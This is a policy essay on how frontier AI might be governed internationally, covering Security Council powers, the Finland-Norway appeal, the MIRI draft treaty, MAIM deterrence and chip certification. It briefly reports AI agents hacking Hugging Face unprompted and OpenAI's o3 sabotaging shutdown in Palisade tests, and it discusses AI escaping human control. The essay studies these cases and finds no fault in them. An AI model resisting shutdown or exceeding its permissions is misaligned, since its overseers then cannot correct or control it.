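China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council in September 2026 for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. He said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he also accused "certain major Powers", apparently meaning the United States, of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. He argued that splitting the world into technology camps holds back smaller countries and produces incompatible standards that endanger everyone's security.

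Many developing countries share the complaint about monopoly, but China also has an interest in making it, because American export controls deny Chinese companies the best chips. Its call for cooperation is therefore partly a call to lift those controls, which are among the few practical ways to stop a dangerous project early. Fu also promoted open-source AI. Anyone can download and change an open-source model, and nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous.

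China backs its support for AI rules with regulation at home, including a requirement for clear labels on AI-generated content. However, reports of Fu's speech include no offer to give foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China has accepted the principle of human control over AI more readily than the United States has accepted international rules, but it is unclear whether China would accept verification.

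### Russia, France, Britain and the elected members

Russia has consistently been sceptical of new rules. It questioned the Council's role in 2023. In 2024 it warned against Western-led norms, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In November 2026 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the foundations of international security, including the UN Charter and the responsibility of states, were as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). Russia's resistance probably has more to do with who writes the rules than with protecting its industry, since it has no leading AI company.

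France and Britain are more willing. In September 2026 the French foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to companies. Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Neither minister is reported to have proposed sanctions or any other penalty.

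Elected members differ over whether the Council should take the lead. Malta wanted it to monitor military AI closely, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute, and in 2025 Greece's prime minister urged it to rise to the challenge of AI as it once had to that of nuclear weapons. But IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that many members at the September 2026 meeting said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed for Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, also describes a sharp divide between developed and developing countries over what makes AI dangerous. A government that mainly fears being left behind may see a ban on large training runs as adding to that danger.

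### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met in September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
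2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first 22 signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries. The founders had recruited nine other European countries, as well as Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister said the safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

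The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and neither did Russia. Italy and Poland also did not sign at first. The appeal is open to more signatures, and by October IPS Journal attributed it to Finland, Norway and "more than 20 other countries". That would mean a few more countries had signed, unless the figure counts leaders rather than countries, as some early reports did.

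Of the Council's fifteen members in 2026, only Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia were among the first signatories. The group matters more in the AI supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres. Their signatures show that two potentially pivotal states worry about advanced AI, but neither has promised to withhold machines or close data centres.

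The appeal does not mention sanctions, export controls or force, and it contains no request to slow down. The proposed institution would convene states after a model crossed a threshold, but the text does not specify what they would do next. This vagueness probably helped attract signatories. Stubb would prefer a UN body like the IAEA but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it carries the UN's name, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

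Choosing capability thresholds would also make early action difficult, because testers may learn what a model can do only once it exists. A compute threshold is a cruder guide to danger, but inspectors could apply it before training begins.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected in the cash.ch article *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years. He said the EU and the United States could already use existing laws, including those against computer attacks, to threaten executives with prison. Such threats would work on companies within reach of American or European courts but would do little about a project run or protected by a foreign government.

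### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials also met that week, on 20 September, and promised more talks on AI safety. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject at the White House on 24 September, where Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to an Axios report on its agreement with China. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' progress since then is unclear.

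The agreement shows that Washington is willing to deal with Beijing directly even though it objects to global governance. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it relies on each government to report its own accidents, and it excludes other countries. If the two later agreed on limits and brought them to the Council, the other members would be judging terms they had not helped negotiate.

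### What a finding about AI would need

Article 39 has no set test for a threat to the peace, so the Council's members would have to decide for themselves when AI poses one.

A destructive attack would be the easiest ground for the Council to find a threat to the peace. Nobody would have to prove that a government had ordered the attack, since the Council's 2014 finding on Ebola blamed no one. That precedent is useful for AI because the agents that hacked Hugging Face belonged to a private company that had not told them to do it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation warns that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and conduct that can be traced to them. Difficulty in tracing an attack would be less of a problem for the finding than for the measures that followed, which have to name somebody.

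Test results could support an earlier finding, for example if a model gave detailed help with a biological weapon. But the developer usually holds those results, and other laboratories might dispute them.

A refusal to admit inspectors would be weaker grounds for enforcement than it was in Iran's case, because Iran had broken a safeguards agreement and AI developers and their governments have no comparable agreement. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons would create one rule of this kind, and could build on a treaty that already bans the weapons themselves.

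The Council could also state its position on AI before there is a crisis. In January 1992 its president declared, on behalf of all fifteen members, that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the Council had already taken a general position on such programmes. A similar statement about AI that escapes human control would not be binding, but a later resolution could cite it. Every member, including the United States, would have to agree to the wording.

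According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, even speeches may matter, because phrases such as "meaningful human control" could slowly become customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. This is a weak basis for enforcement, since the phrase mostly concerns weapons, and a state that openly and persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming is generally not bound by it.

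### Resolutions that bind every state

Instead of naming one project, the Council could impose general duties on all countries. It has done so at least twice.

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. It required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Many of the financial duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, and the Council made those duties binding on every other state in one short meeting.

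Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush proposed it to the General Assembly in September 2003, and the permanent members worked on a draft for months before showing it to the others. The Council held a public debate in which about fifty countries spoke, and adopted the text unanimously on 28 April 2004. China had insisted on removing a reference to interdiction. The sponsors assured worried governments that the resolution did not authorise force against countries that failed to comply.

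| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1540 | What an AI version might contain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | International terrorism | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Training that could produce AI able to cause mass harm |
| Main duties | Criminalise financing, freeze assets, deny safe haven | Outlaw the weapons for non-state actors, secure materials, control exports | License training above a compute threshold, secure model weights, control chip exports |
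| Key definition | None for terrorism | A non-state actor is one not acting under a state's lawful authority | What counts as dangerous, and who may license it |
| Follow-up | States report to a committee | States report to a committee | States report large data centres and serious incidents |

India and Pakistan objected to Resolution 1540 on principle, although Pakistan was on the Council and voted for it. They argued that the Charter lets the Council respond to particular crises, but that general rules should come from treaties, which bind only the states that accept them. When the Council legislates, its fifteen members make law for more than 190 states, and the five permanent members can veto any attempt to enforce that law against themselves.

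Defenders reply that the Charter does not limit the Council to particular crises, and that every member agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. The unanimous votes also suggest that few governments would defend a right to finance terrorists or sell them nuclear material. But consent still mattered in practice. Nearly every state has sent the 1540 committee at least one report, yet many still lack some of the laws the resolution requires. Some never had the lawyers or customs officers to draft and enforce them, and others had little interest in rules they had not helped to write.

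Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor would be the hardest part to copy for AI. The resolution did not restrict the nuclear powers' arsenals, because their weapons scientists act under state authority. But companies build most of the leading AI models. If an AI resolution covered every company, it would apply to OpenAI and its Chinese competitors, and the United States and China would have reason to veto it. If it exempted companies with a government licence, it would restrain only unlicensed projects, and each country could approve its own, however dangerous.

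That second version is still more likely to pass. It would work through national laws, which is how Kratsios says countries should regulate AI. The United States might dislike taking instructions from the Council, but it could accept duties that its own agencies would interpret. Countries without a frontier company would then face limits that the leading powers could waive for themselves. They might well submit a report and change little, as many countries did under Resolution 1540.

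### Where the project is located

The veto would not affect all projects equally, and the Council is weakest where the most advanced work takes place.

If the project is in the United States or China, the host can veto any action. The other members could still put the matter on the agenda and force a public vote, followed by a debate in the General Assembly. That would embarrass the host but would not stop the project, unless the host's own officials were already worried and used the criticism to persuade their government to stop it.

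If an American ally hosted the project instead, the United States might veto action against it, as it has often done for Israel, especially if an American company owned the data centre. But a protector can also fear what its ally is doing. China and Russia voted for ten rounds of sanctions on North Korea, after weakening many of them. With an AI project, the Council would probably reach a late compromise that left out the measures most likely to stop it, and years later a veto would end the monitoring. It might be easier to get an ally such as the Emirates, which has signed the call for verification, to consent to an inspection than to get a resolution passed.

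The Council could act most freely against a state with no protector, as it did over Libya in 2011. Such a state would struggle to train a frontier model by itself because it would need chips or rented computing power from companies in the United States, China or their partners, and those governments could cut off the supply without asking the Council. A resolution would add more if the project was running a stolen copy of a finished model, which needs far less computing power than training a new one. Export controls would come too late to stop such a project, and a coalition would need either the host state's consent or the Council's permission to enter the data centre.

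## Enforcement led by the United States and China

Because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action against AI projects on their own territory, some proposals bypass the Council and rely on the two countries. They might run an enforcement regime together, or each might threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Other governments would have little say in either arrangement, although they supply many of the chips and host many of the data centres.

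### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest.

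Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for any state that broke the rules, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union was the most likely target, and the veto was its main protection in the Security Council, where most members sided with Washington.

The order of the steps was also a problem. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls and penalties were working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors while the Americans kept their monopoly. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet side that states ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay.

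On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A better plan might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and his spies had obtained American designs. But Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report that Baruch's plan built on, thought Baruch's clause on punishment did harm. The report had relied on warning time, because if a country seized the international plants on its soil, everyone would see it and could prepare. Acheson doubted that a promise of punishment would add anything, because punishing a great power for building atomic bombs meant war, whatever the voting rules were.

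### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to the veto in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where only the United States and China would have one at first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and the American government has told the Security Council that it rejects international control. The draft is still useful because it is complete enough to show who would decide what.

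The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can safely test a model for that ability, so the draft instead limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual calculations.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer discloses all code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
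| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of training compute that leading developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but could not train them much further. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, so the enforcing states would not have to prove what the developer intended, a question that has been argued over in the Iranian case for twenty years.

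The draft would also require any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, someone with unmonitored chips would need 7.3 days to reach the first limit, 10²² FLOP, and two years to reach the second, 10²⁴ FLOP.

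A developer with 100,000 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres of that size, and probably those with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could pass the limit in 12 days, so inspectors might have little time. One such run would probably not be a catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger.

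The same limits would also weaken over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²². The draft therefore bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can come up with a better training method.

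### Who could inspect whom

Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and power meters would check what the chips were doing. The draft would also let any member request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, and the suspected country would have to give access within 24 hours. Inspectors could visit the same country up to 20 times a year.

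The Executive Council, which consists of the United States and China, must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada, and China could block one in Xinjiang. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

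Without challenge inspections, the United States and China would each still have their own satellites and spies, and the agreement's technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to both. Smaller members would get far less information. If Kenya or Norway doubted an American denial, it could ask for an inspection, but if the United States refused, it would have to trust Chinese intelligence or go without. The arrangement therefore doesn't meet the condition that states can examine the evidence for themselves.

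### From a complaint to an air strike

Scher and colleagues expect members to begin with diplomacy and sanctions and to use force only as a last resort. The articles on disputes and "Protective Actions" divide the decisions as follows.

| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Role of other members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand an explanation | Any member | A concern is enough | The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days |
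| Order a challenge inspection | The United States and China together | "Credible information" | May request it |
| Find a violation, call for sanctions or demand that chips be given up | The United States and China together | Intelligence, declarations and inspection reports | May join the debate if invited |
| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or a military strike | Any single member | "Credible evidence" of a project under way or imminent | Must not retaliate against a measured action |
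| Review the action afterwards | The United States and China together | The facts, and a public statement from the state that acted | May complain |

Under the draft, sending inspectors to a suspected data centre takes two governments but one can bomb it alone, so a state in a hurry would have reason to skip the inspection. Members must first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. The state that wants to strike would judge whether there was an emergency and whether its own evidence was credible. If that state was the United States or China, it could then veto any finding that it had been wrong.

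Scher and colleagues defend the explicit wording by arguing that states will act when they feel threatened, whatever a treaty says, and that a clear warning deters violations better than a vague one. They also included limits that the 2011 Libya mandate lacked. A Protective Action may not seek regime change or territory, and the acting state must name its targets and its conditions for stopping. It must also stop once the coalition certifies that the targeted activity has ended. These are good limits, but the acting state would apply most of them itself.

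A 1960 treaty shows how such a clause can go wrong. It gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act alone in Cyprus if joint action proved impossible, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974 after a Greek-backed coup, and Turkish troops are still there.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft claims that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter may cover pre-emptive action against superintelligence. That right is hard to apply to an unfinished model, and under Article 103 a state's Charter obligations override its obligations under other treaties. Members might arguably consent in advance to action on their own territory, but countries that never signed have not consented. A coalition that struck one of them without Security Council authorisation would need a legal argument much like the one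 the United States made over the Iran war.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, and it could still be a target of enforcement after leaving. The clause is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built a bomb. It would also give a careful government reason to hesitate before joining, because the United States and China can amend the agreement by themselves, and the other members could neither block the change nor keep their chips and equipment if they left.

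### Would nearly every other state join?

Scher and colleagues claim that a coalition that included the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states. They expect governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members could buy AI chips under supervision, but the coalition would normally refuse sales to outsiders. If that was not enough, it could impose sanctions.

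Joint enforcement by the United States and China would be powerful. North Korea and Iran survived sanctions largely because China kept trading with them, so including China would close the biggest gap in enforcement. A country that wanted large numbers of advanced chips would have almost nowhere else to get them. The Council members would also fund the regular budget, so joining would cost poorer countries little. But China might enforce the rules loosely, as it did with the sanctions on North Korea that it had voted for.

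The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best historical test of whether other states join when two rival powers lead, because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together during the Cold War and both wanted others to sign. It has 191 parties today, but reaching that number took decades, and the states that delayed or refused were often the ones that mattered most. The treaty took effect in 1970, but West Germany did not ratify it until 1975 and Japan until 1976. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, nearly all states would join, but the few that stayed out could still defeat the purpose of the agreement.

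The draft AI agreement is fairer than the NPT or the Baruch Plan in one respect. The United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else from the start, and would give up the most because they have the most AI development to stop. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback. But the draft is unequal in who makes and applies the rules. States without a vote may see it as rule by two countries, with their own strongest companies handing code and data to inspectors from two competitors that can also veto each other's punishment.

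The objection would be most serious in the pivotal states. The Netherlands could not let ASML sell a chip-making machine, even to a fellow member, without the consent of both Council members. Either the United States or China could therefore block ASML's sales to customers in the other country. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a harder case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules through side arrangements, as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT. But nuclear inspectors come from an international agency, whereas under this draft a medium-sized training run in Taiwan would need written approval from an inspector representing Beijing.

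The United States and China could address some of this by giving seats to pivotal states, which the draft allows. But each new member would get a veto, making a quick decision less likely.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book by two leaders of the same institute, proposes majority voting instead. Its agency would have a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten states elected by the other members. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, and every member would have a vote on policy and the budget. Smaller states would have much more reason to join this version, but the United States and China would have less, because eight other governments could send inspectors into their laboratories, which is roughly the position the Soviet Union refused to accept in 1946.

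Probably no voting rule would satisfy both groups. The two powers would be wise to trade away the parts of their control that they need least, such as the power to amend the agreement on their own. They would also be wise to share inspection reports more widely, since states that can read the evidence may accept having no veto.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to lead Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They do not expect the United States and China to agree on much. They argue that militaries want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that states will break a treaty unless it is backed by the threat of force.

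*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. A country that rushed to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either way, its rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They would monitor it through espionage and then interfere, perhaps first by covertly sabotaging a training run and, at the extreme, by attacking the data centre. A government that expects this has little reason to attempt such a project.

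Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading powers are already in MAIM, so the practical question is how to keep it stable. They suggest communicating the steps of escalation clearly, building data centres far from cities, and being somewhat open about what happens inside them. MAIM needs no mandate or coalition, because one capable rival can enforce it alone. But it deals only with states that have something to lose. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, the paper's strategy relies on tracking chips and stopping smugglers, which requires help from many countries.

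Critics, including the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that a rival would know when to act. In nuclear deterrence, a state responds to a launch, which is hard to miss, whereas MAIM requires it to act on a forecast about software. Satellites can detect large data centres but not a decisive improvement in a training method. A state could therefore miss the signs and fail to strike in time, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

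A related difficulty is defining the red line. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. But companies are handing over research to AI piece by piece, so there may be no single day when the change happens. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no neat solution.

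Enforcement also risks escalation, because a country whose most valuable project has been wrecked may hit back, and it may have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, because only the threat of missiles would be left. A government that sensibly secured its AI laboratories would thus weaken the milder forms of deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that non-nuclear options might make a first strike more likely, since an attacker could hope to keep the war limited.

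Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that AI companies are porous enough for foreign spies to follow their progress, that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence has worked elsewhere without perfect clarity. The first point is persuasive for today's companies, which have thousands of employees, but less so for a secret military project. The third is true, but the Cold War also had close calls over false alarms, and a state facing a fast-moving AI project would be under similar pressure to decide quickly.

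Most of MAIM would be hard to justify under international law. A strike on a data centre would plainly breach the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and sabotage that destroys equipment probably would too. Quietly corrupting a training run is a less clear case, and lawyers would disagree over whether it breaks the separate rules against intervention or violating sovereignty. Article 2(4) also forbids threats of unlawful force, so the clear public warnings that would make MAIM more stable would also make it harder to defend legally. The right of self-defence in Article 51 gives MAIM as little support as it gives the Scher draft.

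Governments do not always insist on the law, though. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously within two weeks. When Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007, hardly any government protested. Israel did not boast about the second attack, Syria wanted to hide what it had lost, and few of its neighbours regretted the reactor's destruction. Covert sabotage of an AI project might also draw little protest, which would spare the attacker's allies from having to take a position.

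Countries that host data centres for foreign companies would be at risk. American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia. If a rival decided that a dangerous training run was taking place in Abu Dhabi or Johor, the Emirates or Malaysia would be attacked over a project it might know little about. Local hospitals and banks may use the same building. Iran's attacks in 2026 on neighbours with American bases showed how a host can be harmed by a conflict between other countries. A sensible host would demand to know what its tenants were training, and might refuse the largest runs. These checks could achieve some of what an enforcement regime would, without a treaty.

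### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think that much of this coercion would be unnecessary. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race a terrible idea. A rival that saw the advantage coming might go to war to prevent it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overturn democracy at home.

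If leaders understood this, each would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if they feared the other would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| What the two states do | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each |

Here a state does better by holding back if the other is likely enough to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. On these numbers even quite poor inspections could be good enough, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the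 fear of a mutually ruinous race might be all the enforcement an agreement needed.

The result depends heavily on illustrative numbers. A state that holds back while its rival races scores 0, just one point less than in a mutual race. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the state that held back would be at its rival's mercy, and 0 seems far too high. If that payoff were −20, a state would need to be at least 72 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would help. The paper's assumption about military advantage therefore makes good inspections more important than the paper suggests.

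Katzke and Futerman's model also assumes two rational states, but the projects may belong to companies, to a third country, or to leaders who think the danger is exaggerated. In their own example, a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, will build it. Their disagreement with Scher and colleagues is therefore mostly about beliefs. If leaders came to share the fear, the two powers could restrain themselves with modest checks, and force would matter mainly against outsiders.

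Arms control tends to fail when inspectors would learn too much about a country's other weapons. Katzke and Futerman think inspections of a superintelligence project need not reveal that much, because the project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and not yet integrated into the economy, particularly if governments kept military AI in separate buildings. They admit that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computation.

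### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, because American courts would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore them. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in advanced models and chips.

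They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and a poor Soviet record of compliance. In the German case, other governments lacked the will to enforce the treaty, and no treaty text can supply that will. The Soviet record is more mixed than they allow. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a convention that had no inspections. But it and the United States also destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, with each other's inspectors on site. Russia broke that treaty years later, after the inspections had ended. Together, these cases favour intrusive inspection over giving up on treaties.

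Dodge and Hochberg reply that inspection cannot work for AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They are right about the use of finished models, which Scher and colleagues also consider much harder to monitor than training. A large training run is easier to police because it needs thousands of specialized chips for days or weeks. Whether inspection is feasible therefore depends on whether governments act before dangerous models exist. Dodge and Hochberg's case gets stronger with every finished model that leaks or is released publicly.

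They acknowledge the danger, citing tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But they still want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China and its partners chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and talent. If this worked, it would keep China behind, but it would do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

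It might also not work for long. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that these controls will be useful for five to ten years, and the longer figure assumes much stricter policing than today's. As evidence that people are already evading the controls, they cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. These examples weaken the case for their own proposal at least as much as the case for a treaty. A coalition that cannot track chips with export controls would probably do no worse with inspectors inside Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would have only about six months' worth of catching up to do.

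Both sides would track chips and restrict who can buy them, but they differ over whether China should be a partner in enforcement or its target. The difference is large for countries such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Under the Scher draft, they would follow rules that bind both the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg would use "focused pressure on U.S. allies" to make them give up Chinese customers, with no limit on American developers in return. Those allies might go along because they depend on American protection, as Japan and Germany did when they paid for the war over Kuwait. But they would be joining a contest for technological advantage, and it would be hard to persuade their voters, or anyone in Beijing, that the aim was to stop dangerous AI.

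## Enforcement through certification, chips and market access

Governments can refuse to trade with a country without the Security Council's approval, and several proposals would use this power to enforce rules on AI. Members of an agreement would sell advanced chips and AI products only to one another. If their combined market were large enough, a government might join for the trade even if it doubted that AI was dangerous.

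### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the means to enforce them.
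3. The organisation examines the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Members ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those countries.
5. After some lead time, a country can keep its certificate only if its own law contains these trade bans.

The standards might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train such models, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre that rented computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence.

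The fifth step is meant to stop free riding. If the trade bans were optional, Brazil, for example, could keep buying from an uncertified country and leave enforcement to others. Under the fifth step, it would lose its own certificate for doing so, and with it free trade in AI with every other member. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. But the threat would weaken if one or two of the biggest markets left, because the remaining members would have less to lose by following them.

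Trager and colleagues prefer certifying governments partly because international inspectors inside the leading laboratories could learn valuable training methods and pass them on. Each country's regulator would therefore examine its own companies, and smaller states could ask the organisation to do this for them. But other governments would depend on how strictly the American regulator treated American companies, and the organisation might not see enough to judge this.

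The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a government could keep its certificate while running the most dangerous project in the country. The import ban would be hard to apply to software, because customs officers can turn away a server but could not tell whether a car's designers had used an uncertified model.

### How exclusion changed aviation and banking law

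The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards but leaves enforcement to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether other countries' regulators meet the standards, and can restrict the airlines of countries that fail. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the requirements for them are at least as strict as the international minimum. Rivals can therefore enforce the same standard without trusting each other much.

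Restricting market access can lead a state to change its laws, as it did in Mexico. The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico amended its civil aviation law in the spring of 2023, and the FAA restored the rating that September. The Mexican government had a strong reason to act because American airlines could expand on the same routes in the meantime.

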